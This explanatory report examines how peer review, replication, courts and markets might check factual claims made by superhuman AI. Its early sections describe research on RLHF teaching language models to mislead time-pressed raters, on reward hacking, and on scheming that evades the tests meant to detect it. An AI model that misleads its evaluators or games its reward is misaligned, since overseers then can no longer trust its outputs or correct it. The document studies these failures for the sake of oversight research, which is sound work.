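# Human institutions as checks on factual claims by superhuman AI

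## Why one rater is not enough, and what an institution might add

When an AI system states that a long proof holds or that a drug is safe, the person reading the statement often cannot tell whether it is true. People have long been unable to check most of what they believe about medicine, history or distant wars, and societies have built institutions that check claims on everyone's behalf. Journals send papers to referees, and other laboratories repeat the experiments. Courts let opposing sides attack each other's evidence before a judge or jury. Reporters and fact-checkers trace claims back to their sources, and prediction markets let people bet on what will turn out to be true. Each of these institutions takes a claim and produces a verdict, which may be an acceptance or rejection, a judgment, a correction or a market price.

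AI developers commonly rely on a much simpler check. After a language model's initial training, they pay raters to judge its output, usually alone and in minutes, and use those judgments to shape the model. Once AI systems outperform every individual checker, whether the older institutions could check what a rater cannot depends on how often each institution catches errors, how long it takes and what it costs.

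### How human feedback trains a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a rater would judge a new answer. People are too slow and expensive to score every answer that training produces, so the reward model scores them instead. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

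*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards in this procedure. The true reward depends on whether the answer is correct, the human reward is the judgment of a rater under time pressure, and the proxy reward is the reward model's estimate of that judgment. Training optimizes only the proxy reward. All three rise together as long as raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but when they can't, a wrong answer that looks right is rewarded as much as a right one. Raters also tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long, so training can strengthen those features whether or not the answers improve.

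Training makes the problem worse because it removes the mistakes that raters notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the surviving errors therefore concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that some will not resemble human mistakes. They imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would make that mistake, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

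In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described a gap that widens because AI progress lets models do harder tasks but does not enable people to evaluate harder tasks reliably. Leike expects RLHF to start failing where models can do tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the effect with real raters. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to decide whether to believe it. In a programming task, raters had ten minutes and could run their own tests. RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in the reading task with one reward model, from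 46.7% to 70.2% with another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in the programming task. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before, so reduced effort does not explain the increase in that task.

These figures should be heavily discounted. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the reading task's code and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens before the model received it. They estimate that this left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model never received the story at all, so it could not reward answers for being correct. When they gave both models the full story and switched to a newer base model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking (a rising score with no improvement at the task) disappeared. When they cut the stories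 again, the newer model learned little, though it did not reward-hack either. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In a reply accompanying *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen's side says they withheld the passage deliberately, since real raters with a few minutes cannot check a long source either.

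Both sides accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and the critics add that this has already happened in production systems that learned from users' feedback. The size of the effect in ordinary training with paid raters is still unknown. The rerun is more useful for designing a check. Training made the model much more accurate when it had the source text, but without the text it did little better than guess between the two answers.

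Hiring more raters of the same kind would not make up for what one rater misses. In the programming task, a rater's verdict correlated with the truth at 0.49 and with another rater's verdict at 0.63. If the raters had erred independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24, the square of 0.49. They missed many of the same bugs, probably because they relied on the same kind of simple test.

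### Scalable oversight

Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. It covers methods for supervising AI systems whose outputs the supervisor cannot judge directly. The emphasis has shifted from the supervisor's limited time to the supervisor's limited ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, in which the supervisor's time was scarce and the task was to make the most of a small amount of human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) starts from a system that may be better than its supervisor at most of the skills the task requires.

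*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) briefly surveys several families of oversight methods. In adversarial protocols such as debate, AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. Constitutional AI replaces some human judgement with model-generated feedback based on written principles. Process supervision rewards each step of a chain of reasoning as well as its result. Other methods break a hard evaluation into pieces small enough for people to judge.

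These methods are hard to test, because an experimenter who doesn't know the right answer can't tell whether the method found it. Anthropic's solution was to choose tasks at which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail, so that the specialists can supply the correct answers. This works only for claims that some specialist can settle, and applying the results to claims that nobody can settle requires a large extrapolation. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could enable average crowd workers to evaluate new work in string theory. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable-oversight protocol in production.

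Some kinds of claim are also harder to supervise than others. Experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Bowkis and colleagues contrast such crisp tasks with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which people make systematic errors of judgement. One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of an untested system. Many of the questions that people would most like a superhuman system to answer are also of this kind.

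### How people reach truths that nobody yet knows

People sometimes reach truths that no authority could have confirmed beforehand. Evan Hubinger, who heads Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic and posts in a personal capacity, treats this as a model for scalable oversight. He names four mechanisms that made it possible and gives each a counterpart in machine learning.

The plainest signals are outcomes, such as whether an idea solves a practical problem or an experiment matches the prediction. A developer can likewise reward a model for results that a test confirms. But some fields advance for long stretches without new experiments, and philosophy advances without any. Outcomes also reward people for finding a truth whether or not they publish it, and AI companies, among others, keep discoveries to themselves.

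In peer review, members of a field judge each other's work and award status based on it. Hubinger likens this to training against a reward model, and he includes debate in the comparison because a debater also seeks a judge's approval. He grants that this approach works where checking is easy, as in mathematics, but is sceptical of it elsewhere. He thinks whole disciplines drifted into p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until a result looks statistically significant) because the people judging the papers rewarded interesting results.

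He gives more credit to researchers who care about a problem, work on it for years in good faith and share what they find, including failures. The counterpart is to let a model compute for a long time on one problem, then train it to reach the result without the long computation. He also favours markets, where investors fund ideas they expect to succeed before the outcome is known, though their profit still depends on that outcome. A developer could imitate this by training models to forecast and then rewarding ideas that change the forecasts, a scheme known as market making.

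Several people who replied to him shared the doubt about peer review and took it further. One held that scientific hierarchies do little to stop people from lying and depend on having selected unusually honest people. Another, after 23 years in research, thought the process was corrupting but most of the people were good. Others pointed out that authors have to publish very little data, and that some crude frauds went unnoticed for a decade or two, which suggested that there were many subtler ones. These are anecdotes, but they raise the possibility that peer review works mainly because its participants are honest. If so, copying its rules alone may do little against an AI author that training has shaped to win approval.

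A researcher who designs market mechanisms for AI mathematics replied that review and markets are closely related, because both score participants partly by the signals they send each other. Without any link to outside facts, participants can settle on a shared account that is consistent but wrong. Regularly adding a few experimental results to the scoring should break such agreements, though the researcher had not yet tested the idea. Another reader asked what could work for philosophy, where neither experiments nor markets seem to apply, and that question has no good answer so far.

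Bowkis and colleagues give a similar account of the history of science. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Expert judgement was wrong for decades until repeated testing corrected it. Such correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

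### What an institution has that a rater lacks

An institution has an advantage over a single rater partly because it can take more time. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, panels of three to five readers produced the answer key without a time limit. The three-minute raters therefore failed by a standard that a small institution had set. Such panels cost too much for training at scale, so developers use quick raters and a reward model instead.

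Groups can also draw on different specialists, and their members catch each other's mistakes. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys experiments comparing groups with individuals. In a 1932 study by Shaw, four-person groups substantially outperformed individuals on reasoning puzzles. On the two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. Courts formalize this kind of checking by giving one side the job of finding fault with the other's case.

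Simply adding more people helps less. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty-questions problems. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups with a history of working together detected deception better than groups formed for the occasion. Earlier studies had found no difference between such ad hoc groups and individuals. These tasks are very different from judging claims in frontier science, but the deception result is a reason to worry about putting a doubtful AI claim before a hastily convened panel.

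An institution can also examine how a claim was produced. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. A rater usually sees little beyond the answer. A journal can demand the data, and a court can ask how a witness came to know. Both keep records, so someone with a better test can reopen the matter years later, and appeals give that person a way to object.

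Penalties affect the checker as well as the party making the claim. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less bias towards automated advice. It is less clear how a penalty would reach an AI system, since it has no career or licence to lose. In practice, the penalty would have to fall on the developer or whoever puts the claim forward.

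### Five measures of a check

The same five measures apply to checks as different as a referee, a jury and a market. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of false claims that a check catches. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. Latency is the time between a claim and its correction or confirmation, and throughput is the number of claims the institution can examine in a given period. Independence depends on who pays the checkers, who picks the claims, and who supplies the evidence and tools. The check is weaker the more of these the checked party controls.

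The two rates, together with the share *q* of claims that are false to begin with, determine how far a reader can trust a claim that has passed:

share still false among passing claims = *q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)]

The numerator counts the false claims that pass the check, and the denominator counts all the claims that pass. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false (*q* = 10%) and the check has *f* = 5%, it passes 855 of the 900 true claims. If it catches 30% of the false claims, 70 pass, so about 7.6% of the 925 passing claims are false. If it catches 90%, 10 pass, and the share falls to about 1.2%.

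A check with a low detection rate does little to reduce the share of false claims below the 10% a reader would face without it. The check even increases that share whenever it rejects a larger proportion of true claims (*f*) than of false ones (*d*). With *d* at 30% and *f* at 50%, for example, 13.5% of the claims that pass are false.

An institution's throughput matters because it limits how many claims get checked. Suppose an institution with *d* = 90% and *f* = 5% can check only a tenth of the claims, chosen at random, and the rest pass unexamined. It then catches only 9% of all the false claims, and about 9.2% of the claims that pass are false. That share is higher than if a mediocre rater with *d* = 30% had checked every claim. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

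A delay in correcting a false claim matters most when people act on the claim before the correction comes. Believing in the aether did physicists no great harm. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a mistaken verdict on the safety of an advanced AI system may allow no second attempt, because the developer could deploy the system before anyone finds the error.

Independence can change the other measures, especially the detection rate. For the reading task with the first reward model, Wen and colleagues' figures imply that *d* fell from 59.0% to 34.9%, with the same time limit before and after. At *q* = 10% and *f* = 5%, that would raise the share of false claims among those that pass from 4.6% to 7.1%. The size of that fall is disputed, for the reasons Chandna and colleagues gave, but an institution whose verdicts served as a training reward would face the same pressure. Its record with human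 authors could then overstate how many errors it would catch in the claims of a model trained to satisfy it.

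## Peer review, replication and retraction

Scientific publishing is a good place to start measuring how well institutions check factual claims, because experimenters have planted errors in papers and counted how many the referees found. Large teams have also repeated published studies to see whether the results hold.

### From submission to retraction

An author submits a manuscript to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference. An editor reads it first and either rejects it or sends it to two or more referees, who are researchers in the field and usually work unpaid. The referees comment on the paper's originality, methods and clarity and recommend a decision. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, more than 8,000 reviewers handled 9,122 submissions in four months (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues,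 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

Referees judge the manuscript and rarely inspect the work behind it. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on statistical mistakes in published research, points out that they seldom have the data or the analysis code and wouldn't realistically have time to check them. A study may report dozens of estimates, so referees can easily miss a slip that turns a relative risk of 1.07 into 1.70. Careful checking is optional even in a mathematical field. The NeurIPS form let referees rate their confidence from one to five, and only the top rating included a careful check of the mathematics and other details, so a referee could be "fairly confident" without one.

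Outsiders can usually test a claim only once it is published. Some may try to replicate the study, which means repeating it with new data, but nobody is obliged to. If someone finds a mistake, the journal can publish a correction, which leaves the paper in place, or a retraction, which withdraws it. Both depend on a reader, a rival or an author noticing the problem and pursuing it.

### How many planted errors referees find

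In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper that the medical journal BMJ was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who responded spotted a median of two weaknesses. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. The trial also tested whether referees did better when they didn't know the authors' names or had to sign their reports, and neither made a difference.

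In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues sent the referees of an emergency-medicine journal a made-up drug trial with ten major errors. About two-thirds of the referees did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger test with 607 BMJ referees. Each referee received three papers in turn, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. The referees found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. They most often spotted biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

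The referees who attended a course or worked through a self-taught package found significantly more major errors than the untrained group soon afterwards, but the advantage had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes openness in publishing. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

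A detection rate of about 30% matches the weak check in the previous section's example, which reduced the share of false claims only from 10% to 7.6%. But the experiments measured detection per error, and journals accept or reject whole papers. A referee needs to find only one serious error to reject a manuscript, so a paper with nine serious errors is more likely to be rejected than the 30% rate implies, but if a paper has a single fatal error, the referee has only one chance to catch it.

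Journals also use several referees. If three referees each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). But some errors are much easier to see than others. If each referee had a 60% chance of spotting each error in one half and no chance of spotting any in the other half, the average would still be 30%, but three referees together would find only about 47%, and even a hundred would never find more than half. The real figure depends on how many errors referees have no chance of spotting, which cannot be worked out from averages like Schroter's.

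None of these experiments measured the false-alarm rate, because every test paper was faulty. They also used medical papers, and the most recent experiment is from 2008.

### When two committees judge the same paper

NeurIPS has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so rerunning the process would have replaced about half the programme.

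Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, and each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. The process had not become noisier as the conference grew, but the committees' level of agreement was still closer to chance than to full agreement.

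Disagreement between committees measures noise, not error. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, and so agree perfectly but choose badly. Disagreement can give only a lower limit on error. If every paper had one right verdict, exactly one committee was wrong about each of the 203 disputed papers, so their average error rate was at least 11.5%. Any papers that both committees misjudged would raise that figure, but comparing the committees' decisions can't identify them.

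Many of the papers probably had no single right verdict. Cortes and Lawrence split each referee's score into three parts: a quality that all referees of the paper perceived, the referee's general harshness or leniency, and the referee's own opinion of that paper. Once they removed harshness, shared quality and personal opinion accounted for almost equal parts of the variation. In 2021 the organisers showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. Reviewers stood by their own committee in 45% and conceded that the other was right in only 7%.

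In some of the disputes, one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had overlooked. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. An institution that wants to check facts would learn more from counting such missed errors than from the overall rate of disagreement, which also reflects differences of taste.

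Stricter selection made the outcome more arbitrary. The two committees of 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for the most prominent places in the programme and agreed on only three. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar limit when they counted later citations of the papers from 2014. Referees' scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure a paper's influence rather than its correctness.

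Rejection doesn't remove a claim from circulation either. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Resubmission is fair to good papers that were unlucky, but it also gives false claims several chances to be accepted. A false claim needs to get past only one venue, and if each venue would catch it 30% of the time, it has about a one in three chance of getting past three in a row.

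### Repeating the study

The broadest recent test of published findings comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims of positive results from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance.

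A replication is usually considered successful if it gives a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 55.1% of the claims replicated, or 49.3% when each paper counts once regardless of its number of claims. For another 9.7% of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

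The replication success rate depends heavily on the criterion for success. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 criteria and obtained rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The strictest requires the original effect to lie within the replication's confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the new data. A real effect can fail this test if it is smaller than first reported. The most lenient requires only that the old and new data combined show an effect, so the original result counts as evidence in its own favour. For someone deciding whether to rely on a claim, the right criterion depends on whether the size of the effect matters or only its existence.

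A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The new study may miss a real effect by chance, or its researchers may make a mistake. The two studies may also differ in a way that nobody thought important. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice rests on an assumption about why the effect occurred.

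True claims can fail to replicate by chance more often than the design of the studies might suggest. The typical replication had a 99.6% probability of detecting an effect as large as the original. But real effects are often smaller than published ones, because journals favour significant results. With the median replication sample of 545, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. If half of all claims were true with an effect of that size, and false claims replicated by luck 2.5% of the time, then 17.5% of all claims would be true but fail to replicate, and 48.75% would be false and fail. About a quarter of the failures would therefore concern true claims.

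Successful replication also has limits. If the original study had a faulty measure or overlooked an alternative cause, a faithful replication can reproduce its misleading result. Confidence in a claim therefore grows slowly, as studies with different weaknesses reach the same conclusion.

Replication is also slow and reaches few claims. The programme began with 3,900 papers and considered 1,500 of them for replication. Teams started work on 198 and finished 164, and the combined results appeared between seven and seventeen years after the original papers. The Center for Open Science also lists companion studies that test reproducibility, by repeating the original analysis on the same data, and robustness, by trying other reasonable analyses. These checks take less work than a new experiment and can expose a calculation error or a fragile result, but they can't show whether the original data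 were a fluke. The programme also collected forecasts of which findings would replicate, a method that prediction markets also use.

### How long corrections and retractions take

Journals correct small errors fairly quickly once someone reports them. Margalida and Colomer (2016), in *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality*, studied corrections published between 1993 and 2014. The time to correction was 136 days at *Science*, 232 at *PNAS* and 233 at *Nature*. It lengthened over the period. Many of the corrections were to things such as figures, author details and references.

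Corrections sometimes affect a paper's conclusions. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles that medical reviewers had included in their summaries of the evidence and found that 24 had at least one published correction. The corrections listed 38 errors, six of them major. One article had reported an improvement as significant when it was not, and another had printed the wrong table of adverse events. A doctor who read only the original version could have drawn the wrong conclusion about a drug.

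Retraction is rarer and slower. By *Nature*'s count, publishers retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, but only about two in every thousand recent papers end in retraction. In 2013, Steen, Casadevall and Fang analysed some 2,000 retracted biomedical articles and found an average delay of about 33 months between publication and retraction. The true delay is probably longer, because this average leaves out bad papers that nobody has retracted yet.

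About half of the papers that SCORE tested failed to replicate by the usual standard, but journals retract only a fraction of one percent of papers. This gap is partly justified, because an honest study can be wrong by chance and a single failed replication is weak grounds for retracting it. But it also means that the absence of a retraction is very little evidence that a finding is true.

In March 2020 a French team reported from a study of 36 patients that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helped to clear the coronavirus. The paper helped to make the drug popular around the world. The journal did not retract it until December 2024, long after large trials had found no benefit for patients in hospital.

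The other paper, published in *The Lancet* on 22 May 2020, reported the opposite result. It analysed the purported records of about 96,000 patients and linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. Within days the World Health Organization paused testing of the drug in its international trial. Outside researchers then noticed implausible figures, including more Covid-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere, the company that supplied the data, refused to give independent auditors the full dataset, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June.

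That correction took 13 days, which is exceptionally fast, but came too late to prevent the pause. The referees had read a summary of data that neither they nor most of the authors had been able to inspect. Outside researchers exposed the paper by comparing its numbers with public records, a check that was possible before publication.

### Fabricated papers

Peer review is especially weak against fraud because referees normally assume that the authors did the work they describe. A careful forger can write up invented data as a sound study, with a suitable sample and a correct analysis, and so give good answers to the referee's usual questions about method. To catch the forgery, someone has to examine the raw data, compare the results with outside records or visit the laboratory.

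Paper mills, businesses that produce fabricated or low-quality papers and sell authorship on them, exploit this at scale. Some also corrupt the review itself by supplying false referees or placing an accomplice as guest editor of a special issue. More than 8,000 of the retractions in 2023 came from one publisher, Hindawi, after it investigated this kind of manipulation. In those cases, better detection by honest referees would have made little difference because the authors had gained control over who reviewed the papers.

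Conferences face a related problem when reviewers agree to favour each other's papers. Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS punishes such collusion by removing the reviewers, rejecting all their pending papers and informing their home institutions.

AI has made papers much easier to write. In 2026 NeurIPS ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram gave 273 of them (28%) the highest possible score, compared with about 1% of papers accepted at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The score means that every passage appeared to contain some AI-generated text. It doesn't show that AI wrote the whole paper or that the arguments were bad. The results suggest that fluent prose is now weak evidence that an author put much work into a paper.

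### Referees who use AI

Referees also use AI. *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) reports a survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which 53% of reviewers used AI tools. The share was 77% in China, 46% in Europe and 31% in North America, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). A 2025 survey by IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, found 32%. The surveys cover different fields and may attract people interested in AI. Using AI to polish a sentence is also very different from asking it to judge a paper. Conference rules may forbid some uses. NeurIPS, for example, does not allow reviewers to share submissions with unapproved AI systems.

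*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of approved AI assistance for referees at ICLR 2025. After a referee submitted a report, a group of language models could privately suggest ways to make vague comments more specific, clear up misunderstandings or remove rude remarks. The referee could ignore these suggestions. Referees revised 27% of the 18,946 reports that received feedback, compared with 9% of those in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

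Better reports did not noticeably change the decisions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers whose referees were eligible for feedback and 30.8% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was not designed to test whether referees caught more errors. The feedback system rarely commented even on misunderstandings of a paper, because its designers required it to be certain and to quote the passage that proved the point.

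The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence went further for its 2026 edition, after submissions doubled in a year to more than 30,000. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. Generating the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the web, then criticised and revised its own draft. It did not score papers or replace any human referees.

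Survey respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, most clearly on identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and focused more on minor issues. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. These are volunteers' opinions, and an author may well prefer the more polite of two reviews.

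Biswas and colleagues therefore also ran a planted-error study. A language model inserted one flaw at a time into papers from the previous year's conference, giving 783 test cases, and another model judged whether each review had identified the flaw. The system found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It did best on correctness errors, at 76%, and worst on flaws in how a paper described its own significance, at 45%.

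That 64% is about twice the share that BMJ referees found, but the two figures are not comparable because the papers, errors and scoring methods differed, and no human referees took the same test. Errors written by another model may also be easier for a model to spot than the mistakes of a researcher who has misunderstood the problem. The test counted only planted flaws, so it did not measure how often the system flagged something that was correct. If it raises many false alarms, a busy editor may learn to ignore its correct warnings too.

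A system like the one in the AAAI pilot, which reads 23,000 papers in a day, could check every submission for inconsistent numbers or faulty equations, which no committee of volunteers can do. But authors can use similar tools first. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML, another conference, offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. Such feedback should improve honest papers, but it could also let a dishonest author keep revising until the tool finds no more problems. A reviewing system with the same weaknesses would then find little.

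NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, assess the reviews without knowing which method produced them. This design will compare the quality of reviews more fairly than a survey can, but the area chairs' assessments don't measure how many errors each review caught.

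### A filter or a certificate

Defenders of peer review reply that people expect the wrong thing from it. *On Peer Review* (2010), a scientist's blog post on Occam's Typewriter, argues that review can ensure that researchers did their work properly but can't establish that a finding is right, which other experimenters do by repeating the work and building on it.

The replication results support the second half of this defence, but the first half claims too much. The errors that Schroter and colleagues planted were faults of method, which review is supposed to catch, and referees missed about 70% of the major ones. Defenders of peer review therefore can't claim that it guarantees sound methods.

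The evidence better supports a more modest claim for peer review. Cortes and Lawrence's results suggest that referees can recognise weak papers. Review also tends to make papers clearer and more complete, and trials have found that adding a statistical referee improves the final manuscript. It may also reduce errors before submission, because authors who expect criticism have a reason to check their results. Planted-error studies can't measure this effect, since the experimenter adds the errors after the paper is written.

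Critics think even this is generous. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, who said that if peer review were a drug, it would never reach the market. The comparison is apt in one respect, because researchers have tested many variations on review but have rarely compared it with no review at all. Boudreau's survey of the randomised experiments, revised in January 2026, describes the causal evidence on peer review as limited. This leaves the size of the benefit uncertain but does not show that there is none.

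Peer review offers less assurance for AI-generated claims, because it seems to depend on honest authors. A journal could compensate by requiring the data, code and full record of the work at submission, and rerunning the analysis before any referee reads the paper. This would be easiest for computational results, which a second team can often repeat in hours. Replicating a claim about a drug's effect over five years would still require patients and, in most cases, another five years.

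## How mathematicians checked AI-generated results in 2026

A competent reader can check a mathematical proof line by line without new data, because all the evidence is on the page. If experts in any field can check the claims of an AI system that outperforms them, mathematicians should be able to. They had to try in 2026, and by October they had far more proofs than people to read them.

### When each proof had its own readers

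At the start of the year, AI systems produced only a few results at a time, and specialists could read each one. In February, OpenAI posted its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five of the attempts were probably correct, but another that had seemed right at first was wrong.

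The second round of First Proof was closer to a journal's review. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, thirty expert referees judged 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. The referees did not know who had written the proofs. They considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

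More important results attracted closer attention. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, co-wrote a companion paper verifying the disproof, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Math Proof Verification*. Bloom had reportedly caught errors in an OpenAI claim in 2025.

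An internal Anthropic model found a faster algorithm for 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had widely assumed that no algorithm could take substantially fewer than *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. In October the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams went beyond verifying the model's argument. They simplified it, strengthened it and published it as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), with an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2. People who can simplify and strengthen a proof have almost certainly understood it, so their endorsement is stronger evidence than an ordinary referee's.

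Careful checking takes a lot of expert time, while the cost of producing proofs was falling. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. On 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it announced that a newer model, which it had started training only on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

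### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in a public repository. They concerned 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given its unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

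OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Its spokesperson told reporters that research papers normally improve in this way and that OpenAI would withdraw any it could not repair, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

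The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. That figure counts only problems noticed in the first two days, so it is weak evidence of how many errors remain. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release.

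Ordinary refereeing could not have handled this volume. At First Proof's ratio of referees to submissions, the October release would have needed about 555 referees, who would have written 1,444 to 2,166 reports at two or three per manuscript. First Proof had also chosen problems with short proofs, whereas one of OpenAI's manuscripts was 199 pages long. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that finding each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, which would not pay for many days of an expert's time.

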